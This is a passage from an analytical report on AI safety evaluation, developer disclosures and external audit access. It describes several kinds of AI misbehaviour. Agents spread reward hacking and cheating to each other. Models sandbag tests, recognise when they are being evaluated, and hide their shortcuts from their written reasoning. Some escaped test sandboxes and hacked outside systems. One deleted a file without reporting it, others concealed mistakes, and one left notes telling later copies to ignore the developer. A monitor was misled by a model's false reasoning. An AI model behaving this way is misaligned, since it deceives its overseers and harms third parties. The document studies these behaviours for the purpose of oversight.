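Agents may also behave differently when they work with other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. Reward hacking here means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% cheated if the cheat they saw had been accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated.

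Agents also carried the habit over to new work. Vaid gave them a new problem and an empty record of their teammates' submissions. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen only an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. A developer that measures a 2% cheating rate in solo tests and then sells the model for use in teams could therefore underestimate cheating by a factor of more than 20. These experiments tested cheating on automated checks, and it is unclear whether more harmful behavior would spread as easily.

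Some differences go unmeasured because nobody has written the test yet. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its written reasoning than any current model, but that nobody knew this when the model came out because no benchmark for it existed. Products also change after release, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

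### Not trying hard enough

Weak elicitation is probably the most common source of false reassurance. In November, Gray Swan ran a public competition in which 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models to try to get past the models' safeguards. They succeeded 157,308 times, but only 1,179 participants had any success. The others, nearly three in four, could truthfully have reported that they found no way through.

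Professional testers are more skilled than the average contestant, but there are fewer of them and they often have little time. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* argues that no small team, however skilled, can get a model to do everything that internet users will get it to do after release.

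Millions of users seem likely to find more jailbreaks than a small team of testers, because the number and variety of attempts matter. The argument is less convincing for capabilities. A developer can test a version without refusals and train it further on the dangerous task, which the public can't do unless someone publishes or steals the weights. A small team with this access may learn more about the model's upper limit than millions of customers will. To do the same, outside evaluators would need more access than they usually get.

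### Questions the model has seen before

A test is contaminated if its questions or answers were in the model's training data. The model may then reproduce a memorized answer that it couldn't have worked out.

Contamination raises the score on a dangerous-capability test, so it makes the model look more dangerous than it is. On a test of refusals or honesty, contamination can give false reassurance more directly by making the model look safer than it is. The model may have learned the right response to those particular questions without learning to behave well in general.

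Contamination also has an indirect effect. A developer that knows a capability test is contaminated can easily explain away a high score, and that explanation may be wrong. Dreadnode's results illustrate the problem with a related form of leakage, in which the model finds the answers during the test. On average, cheating accounted for 37.1% of the passes, but the models still solved about a quarter of the tasks without cheating. Accepting the scores would therefore overestimate the models, while dismissing them because of the cheating would underestimate them.

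The amount of cheating that investigators find also varies a great deal. Kouremetis contrasts Dreadnode's figure with an earlier NIST audit, which found cheating in 0.3% of the records from Cybench, a set of cyber exercises. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because NIST's is a share of all records and Dreadnode's is a share of passes. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 described Cybench as "saturated", with pass rates near 100%, and did not report an audit for cheating. Even without any cheating, a saturated test can't show how much more capable the next model is.

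The usual remedy is to keep the questions secret, as Gray Swan does so that they stay out of training data. But outsiders then can't inspect the questions or repeat the test, so they have to trust Gray Swan as well as, or instead of, the developer.

### Recognizing a test

Evaluation awareness could affect even a large and well-designed test. If a model behaves well because it recognizes that it is being tested, even a million runs without misbehavior give little information about how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real.

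*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which models had to say which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts, drawn from 61 datasets, came from tests and which came from real use. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This means that, given one random test and one random real example, it would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time. The human comparison group scored 0.92. Both humans and models spotted tests more easily when the tests involved agents carrying out tasks than when they were ordinary chats.

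A model's ability to recognize a test matters for safety only if it changes the model's behavior, and there is some evidence that it does. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding relevant information. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the researchers also found that models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of being evaluated, so they couldn't rule out that this awareness explained part of the improvement. The true improvement may still have been large, but its size can't be determined from the two percentages.

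Both experiments used models that are now well behind the most capable ones. Newer models are probably no worse at recognizing tests. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) still lists evaluation awareness among the three main limitations of testing only the final version of a model.

More realistic tests are the obvious response, but they may carry risks. The July incidents with Claude suggest that a model accustomed to simulations can mistake a real system for a test.

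### Underperforming on purpose

Sandbagging is the bigger worry for capability tests. Meinke, Schoen and colleagues demonstrated it in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024). They gave models multiplication problems and access to documentation. In one condition, according to the documentation, the developers would remove the model's knowledge of arithmetic if it scored above 50%. In the other, a high score had no such penalty and helped the model get deployed.

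Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 99% of the problems right when it had a reason to do well and 34% when it had a reason to do badly. OpenAI's o1 fell from 82% to 62%. Three of the six models in the experiment showed a clear drop.

The experiment was artificial because the researchers showed the models the incentive directly. It doesn't measure how often a model would underperform on a real weapons test. But safety frameworks create a similar incentive, since a high score can delay a release or lead to further training, and a model may well have learned this from public documents.

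Sandbagging would also undermine the reasoning about failed attempts, because an ability is hardest to find in models that have a reason to hide it. The weapons chapter of Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. Anthropic saw no sandbagging by Mythos 5.1, which is reassuring to the extent that its monitoring would have caught it.

Charnock and colleagues suggest that reading a model's written reasoning can help testers tell a real limit on its abilities from a refusal or an apparent underperformance. However, written reasoning is becoming weaker evidence of what a model is doing. Even in 2025, it was an incomplete account of how a model reached its answer, as Conmy found in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025).

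### A training error at Google

Training can change the evidence a test relies on as well as the model's behavior. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Dragan and Popa describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. The run was small and not part of any production model.

Cheng quotes the results from the accompanying safety report. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, judging by how often the model's reasoning contained words related to cheating, but the features of its solutions that Google associates with cheating became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the beginning of training to 36.4% by the end.

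These percentages measure different things, but a rough calculation can combine them. If the 26% increase is in the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the beginning there were 126 at the end. The number the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to about 46, roughly four times as many. A tester who relied on the written reasoning would have seen a large improvement, even though the model was probably cheating more.

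In a similar Google run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant. This makes it more likely that the penalty, rather than something else about the training, caused the decline. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

A drop in the bad behavior reported in a system card is hard to interpret unless the reader knows whether the developer trained against the same signal it later measured.

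### How much models differ on the same tests

Despite these problems, tests can reveal large differences between models. Gray Swan launched its tracker on December 1 with 17 benchmarks, one of which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant. In one scenario, the agent had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

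GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of the 20 models, cheating in 0.8% of runs. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. xAI's Grok 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rates, at 50.9% and 62.8%. Two models from the same company can differ widely, so a developer's reputation is a poor guide to any one of its models.

The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be due to chance. Smaller gaps are less certain. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate could be close to the one measured for Gemini 4 Neon. The test also used only 25 scenarios. If each model always behaved the same way in a given scenario, a model that never cheated in those 25 could still cheat in about 11% of similar situations.

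Comparing models on the same tasks with the same scoring removes some sources of error, but not all. For example, a model that is better at recognizing tests may get a lower score than one that would behave just as well in real use. The results also come from Gray Swan, which sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it pays for the public ones itself.

The ranking also depends on which danger is tested. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. A customer who chose an agent because it rarely cheats might therefore get one that outsiders can hijack more easily.

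## How reliable have developers' own safety claims been?

Unlike Gray Swan's, most published results come from the company that built the model. How far to trust a company's own results depends partly on how honest and careful it has been. Much more evidence about both emerged in 2026, when several developers had to explain why their models had broken into other organizations' systems during tests.

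### Why a developer's word moves belief so little

A developer knows more about its model than outsiders do, gains from releasing it, and rarely suffers when its reassurances prove false. Together, these conditions suggest that a developer will often call a model safe whether or not it is. None of them would matter much alone. A company with nothing to gain would have little reason to mislead anyone, and outsiders who knew as much as the company would soon notice if it did.

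A developer's safety claims can be unreliable without anyone lying. Its staff have to decide which tests to run, when to stop looking for problems and how to describe an unclear result. With a launch a week away, they can easily settle each question in favor of launching and sincerely believe their answers.

Some invented figures show the effect. Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 new models are safe, and that developers say "safe" for 99% of the safe models and 80% of the unsafe ones. They would then call 971 models safe, of which 891 would be. An outsider who knows nothing else about a model should think it 90% likely to be safe before hearing the developer's claim, and about 92% likely afterwards.

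Suppose a checker with less at stake says "safe" for 95% of the safe models and 30% of the unsafe ones. It passes 855 safe models and 30 unsafe ones, so its approval raises the chance that a model is safe to about 97%. The checker is more useful than the developers, even though it wrongly fails 45 safe models and they wrongly fail 9.

The same figures imply that people should take a developer's bad news seriously. The developers decline to say "safe" for 9 safe models and 20 unsafe ones, so a model they decline to call safe is about 69% likely to be unsafe. For the checker, which raises more false alarms, the figure is about 61%.

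Defenders of self-reporting can argue that the 80% is far too high, because a developer that gives false reassurance risks lawsuits, a damaged reputation and exposure by its own employees. If these pressures cut the figure to 40%, the developer's word would raise the chance of safety to about 96%, almost as much as the checker's word would. Nobody knows the real figure, but the events of 2026 offer some evidence.

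### Anthropic's three incidents become four

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Two days later, Anthropic began looking for similar cases in its own tests. It found three break-ins, which it reported on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Each affected a different organization, and all three happened during exercises built by Irregular, an outside testing company. By then Anthropic had reached two of the organizations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

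Anthropic disclosed the incidents fairly quickly. It identified them within a day of starting its review, contacted the organizations on July 27 and published three days later. But it also interpreted the incidents in its models' favor. It said that it had told the models they had no internet access, so they had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were part of the exercise.

Anthropic had partly changed its mind by August 31, when it named two alignment problems alongside the security failure. On September 9, it published a much longer assessment that revised most of the July account.

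| | July 30 | September 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Three, in six test runs | Four, in seven test runs |
| Earliest incident | April 2026 | January 2026 |
| Material searched | 141,006 test runs | About 481 million transcripts |
| Explanation | Closer to an operational failure than a misaligned model | A configuration error and misaligned behavior |
| Newest model stopping its attack | Grounds for cautious optimism | Possibly luck |

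In July, Anthropic missed the fourth incident because the AI agents it relied on to search for relevant transcripts passed over a set in which the model also had internet access. It discovered the gap in August while collecting transcripts for METR, which has since agreed to investigate the incidents independently. The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

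Anthropic then searched far beyond its cyber tests. A first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. That is reassuring, though Anthropic was again relying on Claude to assess its own behavior.

The explanation changed because Anthropic stopped assuming that the models' written reasoning was accurate. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognized such evidence in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. The researchers also reran parts of the incident with stronger hints that the systems were real. At one of the two points they tested, the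 model wrote much more often that its target might be real, but it went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned its plan only when they stated unambiguously that the target was on the public internet.

One of Anthropic's monitoring systems would probably have missed this incident. It flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it treated the model's repeated claims that everything was simulated as true. When researchers removed the model's written reasoning, the system flagged about half. Anthropic made a similar mistake in July by relying too heavily on that reasoning, and it now admits that its claims about what Claude believed were too strong.

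The most hopeful observation from July was that Anthropic's newest model, an internal research model, had stopped its attack when it realized that the target was real. But when researchers reran the episode from various points, the model usually continued the attack.

The damaging facts in the July account have mostly held up, but the reassuring parts have not. There were more than three incidents, the models' behavior was part of the problem, and the newest model was less dependable than it had looked. The invented example would lead one to expect roughly this, although the company had published within a week of its discovery and had said it would update the account. Not all of its mistakes were in its own favor. On September 10 it corrected two details in the new assessment that had made the incidents sound slightly worse than they were.

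Anthropic found all four incidents itself, but a rival's disclosure prompted its first search, and it discovered a gap in that search while preparing for an outside investigator. Previously, the company had mostly run automated reviews on a sample of test transcripts after the tests were over. Its audits before release had given no warning of misbehavior this severe.

The September assessment also shows unusually clearly how the wish for a good product can affect a release. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first version's training included exercises that reward a model for accepting failure when something legitimately blocks a task. The second version's training left out those exercises and penalized needless clarifying questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees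 found it much more usable, and Anthropic chose it.

The company now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the automated tester was trying to provoke bad behavior. This could happen without anyone falsifying a result, because the safety evidence was ambiguous and the company based its decision on the clearer evidence about usability.

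### What the other organizations reported

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar problem in its own tests that summer. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers on July 28 and stopped the tests within about an hour. In 10 of 122 runs, agents had taken 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to trick a volunteer into accepting malicious code for a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

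These results, published on August 4, made Anthropic's first explanation less convincing. AISI had given the models internet access on purpose, and Mythos 5 still acted against real people. AISI cautions that it can't yet tell when the agents understood that their targets were real. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agents to think they couldn't solve the task within the rules.

AISI doesn't sell models, but it made mistakes similar to the companies'. It had no real-time monitoring designed for this test, and it admits it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. Commercial pressure therefore can't fully explain badly contained tests.

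OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission in late May. But the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know about the agents' message board or understand what it meant. They fixed the immediate problem, and the tests resumed. Hugging Face publicly reported an intrusion on July 16, having heard nothing from OpenAI. OpenAI's own alarm went off on July 19, and the company connected it to the intrusion the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents were also able to read 956 secrets stored inside OpenAI.

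OpenAI's first account was also incomplete. By the end of July, the company had found that the incident affected more outside organizations and services than it had first reported, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026). But OpenAI let outsiders examine the agents' behavior, and on August 26 two METR staff members and a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

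Another episode became public only because of outside research. On September 4, a team led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. The researchers had reconstructed deleted pages from the site's edit history. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

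Eleven days later, OpenAI voluntarily disclosed six more incidents, the earliest from October 2025. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that models had concealed mistakes, invented data and uploaded files to public websites without asking. One unreleased model had written notes for its own later use that included directions to ignore the developer's messages. OpenAI found 27 such notes.

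Google was slower. It confirmed on September 18 that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May, after The Wall Street Journal had reported the break-ins. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) quotes Irregular, which had also run these tests, as saying that it notified all the relevant developers in late July. If so, Google probably knew for about seven weeks before it told the public. It did contact the affected companies, which was arguably more urgent. But during those weeks, the public couldn't take the break-ins into account when judging Google's ability to contain its models.

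Meta has given the least detail. The Information reported the incident exclusively in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, and Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reported Meta's confirmation on August 5. *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026) calls the company's statement very brief and vague. A spokesperson promised a full retrospective, according to Fortune (2026).

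Developers have more information than outsiders, but they don't always look at it, and one team may not tell another. Hugging Face and the wiki researchers made public what they could see from outside before OpenAI did. But an outsider would probably never have found Anthropic's January incident, because only Anthropic could search its transcripts. Developers' better access makes their accounts useful, but those accounts still need to be checked. METR, which had extensive access of its own, questioned Anthropic's judgement about the early-warning threshold for automated research.

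### Promises kept and broken

The testing incidents are few and mostly concern one kind of test. Studies of how well companies keep their ordinary promises give a broader picture, although several date from 2025.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about these commitments, which began in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that the company had kept its promise. The company may still have protected its weights, since there are good reasons to keep some security measures secret.

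The *Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which academic researchers compile, found that companies were becoming less open. Their average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The researchers had changed some questions and added companies, so the fall may overstate how much less open companies became.

Several system cards in 2025 came late or not at all. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March and published a model card about three weeks later, saying the first version was experimental. In August, 60 British politicians accused the company of breaking the promises it had made in Seoul. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a card, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its card in August.

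These delays matter because people are most likely to need a card in the first weeks, when they are deciding whether and how to use the model. Both companies also excused the delays with labels they had chosen themselves, but a model the public can use carries much the same risks whether or not its developer calls it experimental. The problem seems smaller at the leading companies now, since GPT-6.2 and Mythos 5.2 both had cards on launch day.

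In the spring of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each loosened their safety frameworks just before an important release. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a danger in the new Preparedness Framework it published on April 15, and it released its o3 model the next day. On May 14, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats covered by its ASL-3 security standard. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it held to that standard.

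The timing could be innocent, because a company naturally discovers a rule's flaws when it is about to apply the rule for the first time. OpenAI also intended to handle persuasion through its usage rules instead. But when a company changes a rule days before the rule would bind it, outsiders can't tell whether it fixed a mistake or avoided a delay. Announcing the change earlier, with reasons, would at least have given critics time to respond.

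A company can also dispute what its rule means without changing it. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI had treated the model as High for cybersecurity, and the group argued that this also required protections in case the model acted against its makers. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those protections only for models that could also work independently for long periods. Both readings seem possible, and in practice OpenAI decided which one applied.

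### People inside the companies

Employees are in the best position to contradict a developer, because they may have seen the same evidence, but they have had reasons to keep quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements under which they could lose their shares if they criticized the company. It dropped these terms after journalists reported them.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing people familiar with OpenAI's testing, that staff and outside groups had only days to evaluate new models, compared with months for GPT-4. One person who had worked on GPT-4 said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. That may be true of tests that a program can score, but it is less clear that automation can replace two months of people exploring a model.

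In October 2025, Steven Adler, who had led product safety work at OpenAI, complained that the company had made a safety claim without proof, a complaint that applies to most such claims. OpenAI's chief executive had said that the company had been able to reduce serious mental health problems related to ChatGPT and planned to relax some restrictions. The company did publish estimates of how many users showed signs of such problems, but Adler pointed out that it gave no earlier figures for comparison, so readers could not tell whether anything had improved.

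Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 and wrote in a public letter about how hard it had been, there as elsewhere, to act on one's values under pressure. He did not accuse the company of any particular false claim. His letter is some evidence of pressure even inside a company known for caution, but not evidence that the pressure changed a particular safety decision.

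Open letters usually can't show whether a particular safety test was sound. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies released one in July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). So many signatures are a sign of widespread concern, but judging a test requires its records, which confidentiality agreements usually forbid employees to share. The same article relied on an unnamed source to link a second break-in by OpenAI's agents to a cybersecurity test. Anonymous sources can reveal such facts, but readers can't easily judge what those sources saw or wanted.

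Companies have made it easier to report concerns internally. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated January 12, covers AI safety concerns and retaliation. Under the disclosure process OpenAI announced in September, any employee can flag an incident, and anyone who is overruled can appeal to senior leaders. These channels probably help when leaders don't know about a problem, as with the message board in May, but they help much less when leaders want to keep it quiet.

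### Reputation, liability and voluntary disclosure

Developers sell to businesses and governments that care about safety, so a reputation for false reassurance could lose them business. But reputation depends on what people find out. Anthropic and OpenAI published embarrassing details in July and August and received weeks of bad press. Google, whose model had done something similar in May, avoided most of the bad press until September. In the short run, at least, silence did a company less harm than disclosure. Over a longer period the incentive to stay silent may reverse, since customers may come to trust a company more if it reports its own failures.

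Fear of lawsuits has a similarly mixed effect. In the United States, investors can sue over materially false statements in a share prospectus, which may be one reason Anthropic disclosed more about automated research in its November prospectus than in its system card. But liability can also delay disclosure. OpenAI says legal and security obligations may hold up the details of an incident. The threat of damages is also weak for the worst outcomes, because a company can't pay more than it owns.

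Governments have mostly yet to punish developers, though officials have begun to investigate. In an August letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards and disclosure obligations, and argued that the country could not wait for a more serious incident.

Despite these weak incentives, developers have voluntarily disclosed many incidents. Of the 16 company incidents described here, developers were the first to disclose 10, including four from Anthropic and six that OpenAI announced together in September. A victim, outside researchers or journalists seem to have disclosed the other six first. This total excludes AISI's case and counts the Hugging Face break-in as one incident. The count is crude because it gives an unauthorized file upload the same weight as that break-in. It also omits any incidents that companies have kept secret, so it doesn't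 show what share of all incidents developers disclose.

The most impressive disclosures concern errors in training, which outsiders would have had almost no chance of discovering. OpenAI revealed in May that it had accidentally graded the written reasoning of several released models, as *AI News* recounts. Anthropic admitted in August that a fraction of its training runs had a similar fault, and that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed valid warnings about flawed exercises. Google became the third company to report a mistake of this kind when it described the misapplied penalty in October. By disclosing these mistakes, each company weakened a type of evidence it uses to argue that its models are safe.

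OpenAI did something comparable on July 20, when it reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that a model trained for long tasks had failed in new ways during limited internal use. OpenAI's tests before deployment had not caught these failures, and the company paused access to the model. A developer that cared only about appearances would be unlikely to publish this, but the report came out one day before the Hugging Face disclosure, which makes it harder to know how freely OpenAI chose to publish it.

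In September OpenAI set deadlines for such reports. It promised to disclose straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, which generally involve third parties, take longer, and the Hugging Face break-in would have been one of them. OpenAI can issue an early notice in such cases. The promise is voluntary, and the company decides which deadline applies.

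## How much must an outside auditor see?

An outsider with an ordinary account can check whether a chatbot refuses a dangerous request. To check the developer's account of how carefully it tested the chatbot, the outsider needs the developer's files and probably a conversation with the people who ran the tests.

### What each kind of access can reveal

A tester with black-box access can send requests to a model and read its responses. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit requires at least this much access, because it produces evidence of how the system behaves, which documents can't provide.

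Black-box testing can miss problems that ordinary requests don't trigger. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that black-box methods are unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change how a model behaves. Suppose a model stops refusing whenever a request contains a particular three-word sequence from a vocabulary of 50,000 words. There are 125 trillion such sequences, so a tester would almost certainly never find the right one by chance. Black-box testers also can't study the parts of a system separately. If a product refuses a request, they can't tell whether the model or a filter stopped it.

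Developers can remove some of these limits without showing anyone the inside of the model. In a January paper, Charnock and colleagues still call access black-box if evaluators can read the model's written reasoning, test a helpful-only version and switch the filters on and off. SecureBio had roughly this kind of access to GPT-6.2 Astra, which is how it noticed that the model itself almost never refused. Brundage and colleagues count access to written reasoning as gray-box, so a list of what the testers received is more useful than the label.

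Gray-box access can make rare behavior much easier to measure. A model writes in small pieces called tokens, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A black-box tester sees only the token the model chose, but a gray-box tester may see the probabilities too. Suppose a dangerous answer is ten tokens long and the model gives each token a 40% chance. The chance of the whole answer is 0.4<sup>10</sup>, or about 1 in 10,000. A black-box tester would need nearly 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, while a gray-box tester can calculate the figure directly. But the calculation covers only that exact wording, and the model could give the same advice in many other ways.

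Charnock and colleagues also include fine-tuning, in which evaluators train the model further on their own data. This can bring out an ability the model was hiding or had learned not to use. Casper and colleagues class fine-tuning as white-box access, which is another reason not to rely on the labels.

Developers have some reason to worry about trade secrets. Outsiders can work out parts of a model's design from the probabilities it returns, and a list of successful jailbreaks would help attackers if it leaked. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks with confidentiality agreements, accounts that expire, and records of everything an evaluator opens. That seems reasonable, since OpenAI and Anthropic have already shown government testers how some of their filters work and where the known weaknesses are.

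White-box testers can examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a request. They can also use gradients, which show how a small change to the request or the weights would change the output. A program can use gradients to calculate which changes make a dangerous answer more likely, so testers don't have to guess at jailbreaks. Testers can also look for internal signs of dishonesty or sandbagging. On open models, such methods have uncovered harmful behavior that black-box tests missed. But according to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators had not tried them on closed models as of January.

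White-box access carries the greatest risk of leaks, because activations and gradients could help someone reconstruct parts of a model, perhaps even its weights. Casper and colleagues propose an arrangement that, by their account, would let auditors run any white-box analysis they like without being able to copy the weights. The risk of leaks is therefore a reasonable ground for a developer to withhold the weights, but not a good reason to refuse the tests.

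An auditor with access to the weights would still lack a good deal of information, such as how many bad test results the developer threw away. Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box" access for access to a model's code, training data, documentation and internal test results. These materials matter a lot for the biological-weapons claim. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* says that developers' methods and results are often so opaque that outsiders can't know exactly what the tests measure.

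Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks auditors mainly need access to people. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Chiodo considers a million documents as useless to an auditor as none. He may be exaggerating, but an auditor with only a few weeks needs someone to explain which documents matter.

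An auditor's identity can also affect the results. In August, researchers at the nonprofit lab Transluce reported that frontier models behave differently depending on who they infer is asking. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to be more cautious with people they took to be employees of AI companies. An auditor working from an employee's account might therefore see a slightly better-behaved model than customers do. Krywko reports that older models sometimes mentioned recognizing the person in their written reasoning, but newer ones do not.

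### Three levels of access to a model

Charnock and colleagues define three access levels, each combining access to the model, information about it and time. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| | Access level 1 | Access level 2 | Access level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box, with snapshots, a helpful-only version, written reasoning and filters that testers can switch off | Gray-box, with fine-tuning, token probabilities and the filters' responses | White-box, with activations, gradients and direct access to the filters |
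| Information | Topics in the training data, instructions given to the model, how its safeguards work, brief statements about internal tests | Tool settings and a detailed account of how the developer ran its tests | Breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts, filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |
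| Might suit | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Models whose release depends on the results |

The levels are meant to match three standards of access in the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. Charnock and colleagues consider level 2 clearly feasible for frontier companies, because existing safeguards can deal with most of its security risks.

Evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only obvious problems, because they have no time to design new tests or repeat ones that went wrong. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra about 16 working days before its launch. Even this fairly open arrangement gave less time than level 1 requires.

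More of one kind of access doesn't always make up for less of another. Token probabilities can make up for limited time, because evaluators need fewer runs for the same precision. But extra documents are of little use to someone with no time to read them, and even a complete description of the training data may not reveal a backdoor.

### Right about the model, wrong about the company

These access levels are for testing one model's dangerous capabilities. An evaluator with the highest level could test the model perfectly and still be wrong about how safely the company operates. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen.

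Portfolio blindness occurs when an auditor examines a developer's most visible or best-behaved system and overlooks a riskier one. A developer has many models, including research models, versions for particular customers and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. An audit of how Claude Fable answers questions about pathogens could be accurate and still reveal nothing about Claude Mythos, which vetted customers use with different safeguards.

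Configuration drift happens when a company changes something around the model after the audit. It might add a search tool, relax a filter or send some users' requests to a different model. If the company loosens its biology filter on Monday because students complained, an audit completed the previous Friday no longer describes the product, even if the weights are the same.

Brundage and colleagues call the next error non-compositional safety, meaning that parts that are safe separately can be unsafe together. A user could split a dangerous project into harmless-looking questions and ask them in separate chats. The model and the filters might handle each question correctly, yet the user could still get help with the whole project. This error can also make an auditor too pessimistic, because strong controls may keep a model with worrying abilities fairly safe.

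A boundary mismatch occurs when an auditor tests a well-defended part of a company's systems and an attacker gets in through another. For example, a company may check its customers' accounts carefully but protect its training servers badly. At least two frontier companies have already had AI research secrets stolen. The Claude break-ins of 2026 were similar, because they began in test environments that an audit of the public product would probably not have covered.

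To avoid these errors, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to study a company's models, computing hardware and decision-making. They accept narrower audits, provided the auditors relate their conclusions to the company as a whole. A narrow audit can be useful, but a company may be tempted to advertise it as a broad one.

### Four levels of assurance

The same proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which are separate from the three access levels and cover the whole company as well as its models. AALs differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust. A high AAL does not mean the company's safeguards are good, since an auditor could conclude with very high assurance that they are terrible.

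| Assurance level | Duration | What the auditor sees | Estimated cost | Expected readiness, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Typically a few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an interface, with filters on or off; a few internal documents; key staff | $300,000 to $600,000 | Achievable, with early pilots done |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Gray-box access to key systems; samples of logs and training data; computing records; safety cases and decision records; staff from several departments | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
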